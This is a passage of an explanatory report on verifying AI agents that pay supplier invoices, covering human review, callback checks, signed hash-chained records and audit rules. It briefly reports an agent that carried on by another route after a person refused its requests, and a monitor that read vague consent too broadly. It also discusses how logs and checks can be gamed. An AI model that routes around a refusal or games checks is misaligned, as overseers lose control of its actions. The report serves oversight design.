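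Checking a plan in advance also requires the agent to have a definite plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that neither traces nor graphs, two common ways of representing plans, allow both a complete check beforehand and fully open-ended planning. This limit matters little in accounts payable, because an agent that pays invoices doesn't need to invent new kinds of steps.

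Fixed rules also cost little to run. *VReAct* (2026) pairs a fixed-rule gate with an optional AI judge at each level of an agent's work. In a pilot of 47 runs, the gates made eight of the nine corrections at no marginal cost. The pilot mostly tested whether agents stopped sensibly, not whether they were accurate. It is also too small to predict what an AI judge would add elsewhere.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) suggests using symbolic checks for constraints that a program can always decide, and mixed methods for free text. For example, a rule can compare the day rate on a consultant's invoice with the contract. Deciding whether the attached report shows ten days of real work takes judgement, so a person should check it when the payment is large.

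### How often people catch a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it needs. It is a particular danger with agents because most of their requests are fine. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before it runs certain commands, approve 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

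Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of careless review than a high approval rate is, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

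Anthropic's automated check, also an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product and used the study to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and an employee guarding a company's money may take more care. Even so, a rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands leaves a lot of room for improvement.

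In Anthropic's figures, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so their approvals would have added only those 6 refusals to the check. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. People thus tended to miss what the model missed, although they shared no components with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow for this, noting that some cases are hard for both people and AI models.

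People also approve actions they merely find acceptable. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. When a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant, the figure was 46.1%. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so few of the rules decided anything in advance.

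No real money was at stake, and Yan, the sole author, had no access to an ethics board. Some of the seven actions were also fairly welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of each group approved. The lesson for accounts payable is that a rule should specify what has to happen, such as "no change until the supplier confirms it by phone", because "ask somebody about new bank details" mainly postpones the decision.

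Skilled people looking for errors in finished work do better, but they still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks missed. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

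Participants improved from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, but their alertness may not have lasted. They caught the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the effect is real, reviewers in accounts payable would probably miss bad invoices, since they may see hundreds of good ones between two bad ones.

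### Approving an answer or redoing the check

In all of these studies, people saw what the agent had done or proposed to do and decided whether to accept it. The equivalent for a change of bank details is a screen that shows "New account ending 4471, confirmed with supplier. Approve?" and makes approving the easiest response.

Redoing the check means finding the answer again without seeing the agent's. The reviewer is told only the supplier's name and asked which account the supplier wants the company to use. They ring the supplier, ask them to read out the account number, and type in what they hear. The accounts software then compares that number with the one the agent proposed.

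It is safer for the person at the other end to read out the number. If the reviewer reads it and asks "Is that right?", a busy person may say yes without looking. A general confirmation such as "Yes, we've changed banks" is not enough either, because the supplier may well have changed banks, and a fraudster who knows this may have sent the letter. Anthropic found that its automated check also relied on consent that was too general. The check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated some earlier, vaguer consent as covering the action.

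AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, the data sources and the possible consequences. This is better than showing the action alone, but it also presents the agent's conclusion in its most persuasive form. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its automated check sees, so that the agent's arguments can't lead the check to a bad decision. Human reviewers can use the agent's reasoning and still judge independently if they first record an answer from the original documents, and only then open the agent's explanation to understand any difference.

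None of the experiments compared redoing with approving, so the case for redoing rests on argument. That argument is fairly strong for bank details, because a reviewer who has never seen the proposed number cannot simply approve it. Redoing takes longer, but the company has time to do it for fewer than 20 changes a month and for the few high-tier payments that an AI verifier holds, where a person need only redo the check on the disputed criterion.

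### What a human verifier needs

A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to judge a request are not really overseeing anything. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so giving everyone 11 minutes would not prevent the misses. But a reviewer who has to clear a request every minute has no time to make a phone call. Attackers may also try to use up reviewers' time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

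The reviewer also needs the original evidence, in a form that shows what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. One such prompt asked permission to run a short setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. An accounts-payable prompt reading "update supplier 2083, field 14" has the same problem. The reviewer would have a reason to stop if it instead read "The next payment, of 30,000 euros on Tuesday, will go to an account we have never paid before."

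Competence means skill in the work being checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, Python beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. These groups had only six and seven members, but the trend held across all 36 participants. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, the person who phones suppliers should know how invoice fraud works but needs no special knowledge of the agent.

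A refusal must also stop the agent from getting the same result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on by another route. The accounts-payable agent might respond to a refused bank-detail change by creating a new supplier record with the same account number. The accounts software should therefore block the bank account as well as the request. The reviewer also needs protection from pressure by colleagues when an important supplier complains about a payment the reviewer held. Mondaq's commentary recommends that organisations treat stopping as the expected response when something looks wrong.

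### When two people are really two checks

Companies have two purposes in requiring two people to make a change, and the same arrangement may serve only one. The first is to stop a dishonest employee from acting alone, as Leeson could at Barings. This works if neither person can complete the change without the other and they do not collude. The second is to catch honest errors, which requires both people to do the check.

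Suppose two reviewers, working carefully, would each miss 30% of bad changes. If their misses were unrelated, 9% of bad changes would get past both. But suppose each relaxes because a colleague is also looking, and their miss rates rise to 60%. Then 36% would get past both, which is more than the 30% one careful reviewer would miss alone. These rates are invented, and the people in the experiments above all worked alone, but a second signature can do harm if it makes both reviewers less careful.

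Reviews by two people come closest to being independent when each person obtains the evidence separately and records a finding before seeing the other's. Neither should manage the other, and either should be able to stop the change. One test is to suppose the first person was wrong and ask what in the second person's work would come out differently. Nothing would if the second person only read the first person's note.

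Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check in one narrow area, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint reader on a door. It also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of remote biometric identification, so this exception could cover a large share of these systems.

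This is the wording the EU adopted in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so an organisation that must comply should work from the consolidated text. The two-person duty does not apply yet because it is one of the high-risk duties the EU postponed.

The Act says little about how separate the two people must be. Recital 73, which explains the requirement, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that it could be sufficient for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Two colleagues who look at the same match on the same screen might therefore comply, even if one just accepts the other's decision. Article 14(5) does not apply to supplier payments, and a company that uses its wording for bank-detail changes should add the conditions above.

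### A combined check for a change of bank details

Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives a letter with a supplier's new account number and proposes the change. The company holds the change while three steps run in order.

1. **Rules.** A program tests the account number's check digits, looks for any other supplier with the same account, and confirms that nobody has edited this supplier's contact details in the past 90 days. This catches most copying errors, a single account hidden behind several supplier names, and some frauds that begin with a false change of phone number. A forged letter with a valid new account number will pass.
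2. **A call to the supplier.** A member of the financial controller's team takes the number from the protected directory, rings the supplier and asks someone to read out the account number. This catches the forged letter. It also catches a copying error that happens to produce a valid number. It fails if the caller skips the call, rings the number printed in the letter, or is working with the fraudster.
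3. **A second person.** Another member of the team, who neither manages nor reports to the caller, looks up the supplier in the directory, rings a different contact there and again asks for the account number. This person does not see the caller's result. The step catches a call that never took place, a number the caller misheard, and a dishonest caller or a dishonest employee at the supplier. If the supplier is a one-person business, the second person has to ring the same contact, and the check on that contact's honesty is lost.

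The accounts software makes the change only if the program reports no problem and both callers have typed in the account number that the agent proposed. The rules run first because they take almost no effort and save the callers from ringing about plainly faulty requests. A pass may also make the callers overconfident, much as the passing checks may have reassured Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, so each caller has to produce an account number and can't simply approve the change. At two ten-minute calls per change, fewer than 20 changes a month take less than seven hours.

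The rules catch hardly any well-made forgeries, so against those the company has only the two calls. If each call catches 90% of bad changes and their misses are unrelated, about one forgery in 100 will get through, compared with one in 1,000 if the rules were as effective as a call. But the calls can fail for the same reason, because both callers use the same directory. If a fraudster invented the supplier and the company entered the fraudster's phone number when it first opened the account, both callers will reach the fraudster, who will read out the right number each time. Only checking that the supplier exists before first adding it to the directory would catch this.

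## Recording the evidence for each verdict

A verifier's pass protects a payment only if the company can show that the pass belongs to that payment. The verification record links the two by storing who checked what, on what evidence and with what result. The accounts software reads the record just before the money leaves, and an auditor might read it a year later, when staff may no longer remember the invoice.

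Digests, signatures and hash chains are long-established techniques, but the schemes that combine them into records of agent actions are proposals from 2026. Only one of the schemes below comes with a comparative experiment, which was a simulation.

### One payment from proposal to release

Suppose that this time the agent finds the 1,500-euro credit note that the supplier enclosed with its 14,200-euro invoice. It then proposes to pay 12,700 euros, which is a high-tier payment.

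1. **Fix the action.** The accounts software writes out every detail that affects where the money goes: the payee, the payee's account number, the amount, the currency, the documents the payment settles, and a request number that it will never use again. It then computes a digest, a short code that changes if the content does. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters.
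2. **Read the sources.** The verifier fetches the invoice, the order and the credit notes from the ledger through its own connector, and the account number from the protected copy of the supplier file. It ignores the agent's summary.
3. **Tie the verdict to the action.** The verifier signs a record that contains the payment's digest, the result, and a digest of the payment policy it applied.
4. **Recheck at the point of effect.** Just before the order goes to the bank, a gateway that the agent cannot alter computes the digest of the payment it is about to send. It releases the money only if this matches the digest in the signed record and the pass is still valid.

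Both sides have to write the payment in exactly the same format, because "12700" and "12,700.00" are the same amount but produce different digests. *The evidence. Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) prescribes a standard format. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that an individual can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft also requires verifiers to reject any text in which the same field appears twice. A lenient program that finds two amounts silently keeps the last one. If another program kept the first, the verifier could approve one amount while the bank software paid the other.

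A version number alone is not enough to identify the policy, because somebody could edit the document without changing the number. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), another Internet-Draft, requires every receipt to carry the rule document's digest as well as its name. If the digest is missing, the action does not go ahead. The digest also ties each verdict to the policy it was made under. If the company cuts its tolerance from 2% to 1% in November, an October payment that differed by 1.8% is still a correct pass under the October policy. The company has to keep the old policy, though, because nobody can check the digest without the original text.

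### How a genuine approval can pay the wrong account

Suppose the company stored only "request 5512: verified". The verifier passes the request at 10:04, and the accounts software sends its payments to the bank at 16:00. At 14:30 the agent reads a forged email and changes the account number on the request from one ending in 0318 to one ending in 4471. The agent doesn't change the supplier's record, so the check on bank-detail changes isn't triggered. At 16:00 the software finds the word "verified" and sends 12,700 euros to the fraudster.

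The verifier correctly approved a payment to one account, but the software used that genuine approval for a payment to another. If the digest had been in place, the gateway would have computed a different code at 16:00 and refused the second payment.

The digest also has to cover the right fields. If the request named the supplier only by number and the bank software looked up the account at 16:00, someone could redirect the money by editing the supplier file, and the digest would not change. He and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Admission Control*, require including every field that affects what the action means or how it runs. They propose a gate that issues a signed certificate for an action once it has the required evidence.

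Checking the digest doesn't stop the same payment from going out twice, because both copies match. He and Yu therefore make each certificate single-use. The gateway marks the certificate as used before sending the order, and if two copies arrive together, only one gets through. If the gateway crashes between those two steps, the payment never leaves and someone has to get a new certificate. This is the better failure for payments, since a late payment usually costs less than recovering a duplicate.

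### Checking again at the last moment

Even if the payment stays the same, another credit note could arrive or the controller could withdraw the approval. Koch proposes that the runtime recheck the digests of the action and the policy, whether the authority is still valid, whether anyone has already used the approval, and whether the action is within scope.

He and Yu also limit how long a certificate lasts. Each piece of evidence has a maximum age, and the certificate expires when the first piece does:

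expiry = earliest of (time of reading + maximum age).

Suppose the verifier reads the ledger at 10:02 and the supplier file at 10:03. The policy accepts a ledger reading for eight hours and a supplier-file reading for six, so the readings expire at 18:02 and 16:03. The certificate expires at the earlier time, 16:03. If the payment run slips to 16:30, the verifier has to read the supplier file again and issue a new certificate.

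He and Yu tested their gate on simulated database failovers, in which a standby copy takes over from the main database. They ran seven versions of the gate through 13 scenarios with 30 variations each, for a total of 2,730 trials. The version that checked only permissions let through 180 harmful actions in its 390 trials. The full design let through none and completed 120 actions without harm. When they removed the last-moment recheck, the gate let through 30 harmful actions, all in a scenario where the standby went offline after the approval.

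This evidence is weaker than the number of trials makes it look. The variations changed little more than names and sizes, so 30 harmful actions amount to one scenario failing 30 times. He and Yu also built the scenarios around their own mechanisms and used no language model. A simpler gate with no certificate, which reread the live conditions before acting, completed the same 120 actions. It failed in only one scenario, where three approving sources all depended on the same faulty source. The experiment therefore supports rechecking live conditions more than using certificates, although a company also needs a certificate, or something like it, as a record.

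Even a last-moment recheck leaves a short gap before the action takes effect. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that the decision and the change must be one indivisible step. A company can do this inside its own database with an instruction such as "replace the account number only if this record is still version 17", which the database rejects if anyone has edited the record since the check. A bank is unlikely to make a payment conditional on the company's ledger, so for payments the company can only keep the gap short.

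The record must also allow for unknown outcomes. If the connection drops after the gateway sends the order but before the bank replies, the company doesn't know whether the bank paid. Schrock (2026), in *The EMILIA Protocol*, also an Internet-Draft, marks such an action "indeterminate" and forbids sending it again until authenticated evidence from the bank shows whether it paid. Schrock keeps "verified", "authorized", "invoked" and "executed" as separate states, with one identifier for the action throughout. If the company later recovers a wrong payment, the recovery is a new action and needs its own record.

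### Koch's rules for evidence

A company can have a file full of evidence that does not support the payment. Koch sets out a sequence of stages that evidence has to pass, and passing one does not imply passing the next. Evidence may be present but incomplete, complete but insufficient for the claim, or sufficient for the claim but tied to an old policy or a different payment. Even evidence that has none of these faults only makes the action eligible, and the recheck at the point of effect still has to authorise it.

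Koch decides whether evidence is sufficient by giving every source a profile, which lists the properties that source may establish. Neither the source nor the agent can write its own profile. For the 12,700-euro payment, the company might require three properties: the amount is right, the account belongs to the supplier, and nobody has already paid the invoice. The matching program may establish the amount, the protected supplier file may establish who owns the account, and the payment ledger may establish that nobody has paid the invoice. If the matching program's output also contained the line "supplier confirmed by phone", the strict version of Koch's rule would reject the entire output, because a matching program cannot establish this.

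The claim has enough evidence when

required properties ⊆ all properties that passing sources may establish and do report,

and no source for the same claim reports a fail or an error. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right.

The ban on contradictory results also stops an orchestrator from rerunning a failed check until it passes. Under Koch's rule, four failures and one pass would block the change, if the record keeps all five results.

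He and Yu are less strict than Koch about disagreement. Suppose three people ring a supplier and the policy requires two of them to confirm the account number. Two confirm it, and the third hears a different number. Koch's rule blocks the change, but He and Yu's default allows it because the policy requires two callers and only one gave a contrary answer. They also let a policy give each source a veto. The company should do this for bank details, since the caller who disagrees may be the only one who reached the real supplier.

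He and Yu add a useful distinction between violated and unknown conditions. If the account number does not match, their gate denies the payment. If the verifier cannot open the supplier file, the gate requests the missing evidence and keeps the check pending. If a system records both cases as "not passed", somebody has to work out whether to investigate fraud or restart a connector.

Koch also wants the verifier to record, with each piece of evidence, what would make it out of date. A credit note that arrives at noon invalidates the finding about the amount but not the one about the account, so the verifier needs to repeat only part of the check. If nobody can tell whether the ledger has changed, Koch wants the verifier to repeat more of it.

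These rules determine which sources count as evidence but don't ensure that those sources are correct. If the protected supplier file already contains a fraudster's account number, a payment to that account will satisfy every rule.

### A completed verification record

The word "verified" should always come with the details that *When Agents Act Unwatched* asks for, including what happens if the check fails. For request 5512, a screen in the accounts department could show: "Amount and account verified by V2, a different vendor's model, from the ledger and the protected supplier file. A fail holds the payment." The full record needs more detail. All the entries below are invented.

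| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay 12,700.00 euros to supplier 2083, account ending 0318, for invoice 7741 less credit note 7802; request 5512 |
| Digest of the action | Begins 7c1e 90b2 |
| Tier and reason | High; amount between 10,000 and 100,000 euros |
| Policy | Payment policy 12; digest begins e41a 06d7 |
| Independence required | Koch I3; P, S, E at least 1, 2, 2 |
| Independence achieved | Koch I3; P, S, E of 1, 2, 2 |
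| Verifier | V2, run by the financial controller's team |
| Verifier's lineage | Vendor B's model 3.1 (declared by vendor); rule file 12 and connector L2 (confirmed as loaded); company cloud and accounts database |
| Agent's lineage | Vendor A's model 5.0 (declared by vendor); connector L1 (confirmed as loaded); company cloud and accounts database |
| Evidence read | 10:02, ledger: order, invoice, credit note and payment history. 10:03, protected supplier file: account number. A digest of each document is attached |
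| Scope of the reading | All 37 ledger documents for this supplier since 1 January; reading finished; none excluded |
| Result | Pass: amount equals invoice less credit notes; account matches supplier file; no earlier payment |
| Not checked | Quality of the supplier's work; documents that reached the ledger after 10:02 |
| If the check fails | Payment stays on hold; only the financial controller may overrule, with a written reason |
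| Time and expiry | 5 October 2026, 10:04; expires 16:03 |
| Previous record | Digest begins 52d8 b31f |
| Signature | Made with V2's key, which neither the agent nor the accounts-payable team can use |

The record shows required and achieved independence separately because they can differ. If V2's vendor had switched to the agent's model family without notice, S would be below 2, and the gateway should hold the payment even though the result is a pass. Zagarella (2026), in another Internet-Draft, similarly wants a provable record of why an action needed a given level of assurance and whether it received that level.

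The notes in brackets follow Koch's suggestion to mark each part of a lineage as declared, inferred, verified or unresolved. The company can confirm for itself which rule file V2 loaded, but it usually has to rely on the vendor to say which model V2 used.

The "not checked" entry is easy to leave out because a verifier that has passed a payment has no obvious reason to list what it did not check. But if the supplier's work turns out to be worthless, the entry shows that nobody should have relied on the pass as evidence of the work's quality.

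The bank's confirmation arrives after V2 has signed, and adding it to the signed record would invalidate the signature. The company should store the confirmation as a new entry with the same action digest. It should also keep records of the payments that it blocked. Msebenzi requires this because a log containing only successes cannot show that a gate ever stopped anything.

A detailed record can do harm if too many people can read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends different views of one record for different readers, with limits on access and retention. An auditor needs V2's lineage, for example, while a supplier who disputes a payment needs only the action, its basis and a contact. Storing digests of the documents, with pointers to the ledger, also avoids creating a second archive of invoices. An auditor can still confirm that the invoice in the ledger is the one V2 read.

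### Four grades of evidence

The record is useful to an auditor only if the people it might embarrass could not have altered it unnoticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest form of tampering it would reveal. This grade is the E in the company's (1, 2, 2).

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering it reveals | Tampering it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | Any |
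| 1 | A log that the provider or operator controls | The agent alters its own history | The operator, host or provider alters the log |
| 2 | Signed records in a chain, with an outside witness | Also, anyone rewrites a record after the witness has its digest | The provider invents a record before that |
| 3 | Records made in attested hardware, signed and witnessed | Also, the provider invents a record | Somebody has broken the hardware's own security |

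Attested hardware is a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of exactly which code it is running. An auditor can compare that statement with the published code to confirm that this code produced the record. The record can still be wrong if the code read false input, such as a false invoice.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an invented procurement agent whose operator later rewrites the log of exceptions. An internal audit team that works from the provider's ordinary logs cannot detect this, however carefully it repeats the agent's checks, because it has only the altered log. With a witnessed log, the team can detect the change because the altered log no longer matches its digest. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive this from how the records work and have not tested it on a running system.

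The evidence for a verdict gets the grade of the weakest record the verdict depends on. For a change of bank details, the verdict may depend on an account number that a caller wrote in a personal notebook. The evidence would then get grade 0, even if every other record were signed and witnessed. Callers therefore have to type their answers directly into software that signs and chains them.

### A chain of three records

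A hash chain links records by including each record's digest in the next record. In a small example, each record contains, besides the previous digest, only the last four digits of the account that the verifier passed. Its digest is the remainder after multiplying the previous digest by 31, adding the four-digit number and dividing by 997. The first record uses 100 as the previous digest.

| Record | Account passed | Calculation | Digest |
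|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0318 | 31 × 100 + 318 = 3,418 | 427 |
| 2 | 6190 | 31 × 427 + 6,190 = 19,427 | 484 |
| 3 | 5560 | 31 × 484 + 5,560 = 20,564 | 624 |

A real chain applies SHA-256 to the whole record. With three-digit digests, anyone could quickly find another account number that gives the same remainder, but nobody knows how to quickly find another record with the same SHA-256 digest.

Suppose an employee diverted the second payment to an account ending 4471 and wants the log to show that the verifier approved it. The employee changes 6190 to 4471 in record 2. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 427 + 4,471 = 17,708, which leaves a remainder of 759. The stored digest is 484, so the auditor can see that the record doesn't match it.

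An employee who controls the whole log can hide the change by recalculating every digest it affects. Record 2 now has the digest 759, and the calculation for record 3 becomes 31 × 759 + 5,560 = 29,089, which leaves a remainder of 176. Every link in the new chain is correct, so an auditor who has only this copy cannot tell that an earlier version existed.

An outside witness solves this by keeping the last digest. If the company's bank or external auditor received 624 on the evening of the third payment, a chain that ends in 176 cannot be the original. The witness holds only a number and never sees the invoices. Msebenzi suggests using a public log for this, but warns that a log entry shows only that somebody submitted a digest, not that the action took place as described.

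If V2 signs each record with its own key, the employee cannot produce a valid replacement for record 2, but whoever controls V2's key still can. In Msebenzi's scheme, the operator of the software that ran the agent signs the records, so the signature does not stop that operator from signing a false record.

Somebody can also delete the most recent records without breaking the chain. Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still link correctly, so Msebenzi's draft is wrong to state that the records alone reveal any removal. The draft allows a signed checkpoint that gives the number of records and the last digest, but makes it optional, so a dishonest operator could delete the checkpoint too. A witness who had received the last digest, 624, would notice the deletion.

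The witness protects only the records covered by digests it has already received. If the company sends one digest each night, someone could rewrite that day's records before it is sent. For the 200 high-risk and critical actions a month, the gateway can send the latest digest to the witness and wait for confirmation before releasing each payment. The confirmation also establishes the latest time the record could have been made, which the verifier's own clock does not prove.

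### Intact records that cover only part of the evidence

Even when the chain is intact, a reading stored in it can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that, in the register of web addresses mentioned earlier, the verification company excluded 82 addresses (2.4%) as possibly incomplete. For 74 of them, the reading stopped exactly at the reader's size limit. The other eight were compressed pages that the reader had cut off at the limit and that expanded past it when unpacked.

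The digest of a truncated page is correct for the text it covers, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. That would still be true if the company signed the digest, witnessed it and produced it in attested hardware, which would earn it grade 3. For accounts payable, the missing part might contain the credit note.

The same company found that comparing page lengths would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose digest changed between readings, because their length stayed exactly the same. A verifier that compared only the size of an invoice file would probably miss an altered account number too, because the new number has as many digits as the old one.

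Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state its scope: whether the reading finished, what set of items it came from, and what it left out and why. A record that doesn't state its scope may be used only to support conclusions about what the verifier observed. They keep scope separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness doesn't determine how hard it is to forge or alter.

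In the sample record, the scope entry lists all 37 documents as read by V2. That entry comes from V2's side, and a connector that silently stops at 50 documents might report that the reading is complete. The ledger should therefore supply its own count by a separate route, and the verifier should return "inconclusive" if the two counts differ.

### The status of the Internet-Drafts

None of the four Internet-Drafts is an adopted standard. The IETF lists Msebenzi's draft, last updated on 28 July 2026, as an active individual draft with no stream assigned, which means it is not on a path to publication. Krausz's and Schrock's are also individual drafts. All three ask for "informational" status, so they would not become internet standards even if the IETF published them.

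An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. Krausz's draft expires on 14 December 2026, Schrock's on 22 January 2027, Msebenzi's on 29 January and Zagarella's on 25 February. None of these drafts is an IETF standard, so a contract that requires "compliance with the IETF standard for agent evidence" doesn't identify any document. A company using one of these formats should name the draft and its version number in the contract, and keep a copy.

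Msebenzi's format has a field meant to link the record of an action to the approval that came before it, but he acknowledges that in the reference software the field contains only the record's own digest. A company could produce valid records with that software and still be unable to show which approval, if any, a payment relied on.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 applies to high-risk AI systems, which probably do not include an agent that only pays suppliers. Under the wording the EU adopted in 2024, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market, and by the organisation that uses it.

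The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who did the two-person check under Article 14(5). For other high-risk systems, the Article states the purposes of logging but lists no fields.

Article 12 does not require a log to tie a verdict to an exact action, describe a verifier's separation from the system, carry a signature or reveal tampering. A grade 1 log under the operator's control could satisfy its wording. Krausz describes his receipts as aligned with Article 12, and they may well help a company meet it, but they are more specific than it requires.

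Other articles of the Act require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The accounts-payable company needs to keep its records longer, because the outsider who assesses its verification arrangement comes only once a year.

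## Tracking inspections that are still pending

A verification record describes a completed check. The accounts-payable company also has pending inspections, which are required checks that are not yet complete. If it loses track of one, a supplier can go unpaid for weeks, or a wrong payment can go unnoticed until it is too late to recover the money.

The oldest rules for tracking pending inspections are US law, written for nuclear plants. The schemes for AI agents are proposals that have been tested on simulated cases at most. The queue figures below come from a model with assumed rates.

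### Held actions and completed actions

Two pending inspections can look alike on a list but need very different treatment, depending on whether the action has already happened. Suppose the agent proposes to pay a builder 48,000 euros. If the gateway holds the payment until somebody approves it, a slow inspection delays the payment and may lead to a late fee. If the payment went out on Friday and still hasn't been inspected, each day of delay makes the money harder to recover.

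*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that, by default, an agent's irreversible actions wait for a person and its reversible ones run without asking. Under that default most payments should wait, because a bank transfer is hard to undo. The company makes an exception for the low tier, where each payment is under 1,000 euros and holding 19,000 actions a month would stop the department's work. Only low-tier actions may routinely go ahead before their inspection, which is due within three working days. Medium, high and critical actions wait for inspection unless an authorised person releases one early under one of the recorded exceptions described below.

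The 18,700 low-tier actions outside the monthly sample have no required inspection. They aren't pending, and listing them would bury the ones that are.

A late inspection can still prevent harm. In *SARC*, a proposed set of runtime controls for agents, Besanson (2026) points out that a check made after an action can stop only the next one. If the inspection of a 640-euro payment to a stationer is overdue, the company can hold its next payment to that stationer until somebody has done the inspection.

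### Hold points and tags in the nuclear rules

A hold point is a step that work may not go past until it passes a named inspection or someone formally waives that inspection. The model here is Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which sets quality rules for American nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. The rules date from 1970 and were last amended in March 2026, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

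Criterion X requires inspection by people other than those who did the work. If a plant needs mandatory hold points, its documents must identify them. Work may not continue past a hold point without the designated representative's consent.

When nobody can usefully inspect the finished work, the same criterion requires the plant to monitor the methods, equipment and people while the work goes on. The accounts-payable company has this problem with buried pipes. If it wants evidence for the invoice, somebody has to visit the site before the contractor fills in the trench.

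Criterion XIV requires stamps, tags, labels or other markings that show the inspection status of each item. Where necessary, they must identify items that have passed, "to preclude inadvertent bypassing of such inspections and tests". Because the mark stands for a pass, a pipe without one hasn't passed, whether an inspector rejected it, forgot it or was never told about it.

The company's gateway releases a payment only if it finds a matching pass. Payment software can easily be written to release any payment without an open objection instead, but it would then release payments whose inspections nobody has started.

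Appendix B sets no deadline for inspections and does not specify what happens when one is late. At a hold point, the work stops. An invoice has a due date, so the company has to add its own deadline and its own rule for late inspections.

### Seven states of an inspection

Status formats for agents often describe the task but not its inspection. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting what agents are doing, has the states "awaiting-approval" and "timed-out", which suit a held payment. But it has no state for completed work that hasn't been inspected. A task also can't leave the "completed" state, so a payment that failed an inspection after completion would still show as completed.

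The company therefore keeps two fields. One shows whether the agent's action is held, carried out or cancelled. The other shows the state of the inspection:

| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The tier rules call for an inspection, and no inspector has taken it | Assigned, expired, waived |
| Assigned | A named inspector has accepted it | In progress, expired, waived; required, if the inspector hands it back |
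| In progress | The inspector has opened the evidence | Passed, failed, expired; required, if the inspector cannot finish |
| Passed | This exact action met every criterion | Expired, if the pass lapses before the action takes effect |
| Failed | The evidence shows that the action breaks a criterion | None |
| Expired | The deadline went by without a result, or a pass or waiver lapsed | None |
| Waived | An authorised person allowed the action without the inspection, within stated limits | Expired, if the waiver lapses before the action takes effect |

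Nobody can waive an inspection that is in progress, because that would let somebody cancel a check that was about to fail. If the inspector hands the inspection back unfinished, the findings so far stay attached to it.

A failed inspection stays failed, because a corrected payment counts as a new action. If the financial controller overrules the fail, the company records the override as a separate decision. When an inspection expires, the company opens a new one that keeps the date the check first became necessary. Otherwise a team could let an inspection lapse every Friday and reopen it on Monday, and nothing on the list would ever look more than a week old.

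Sometimes the verifier can't reach a verdict. *Bounded Loops* (2026) allows a check to return "incapacity" only if somebody called it incorrectly or it can't read a reference file it depends on. An empty or malformed file from the agent counts as a rejection. For the company, an offline ledger leaves the inspection pending, while a payment submitted without an invoice fails. If a missing invoice also left the inspection pending, an agent could avoid a fail by omitting the invoice.

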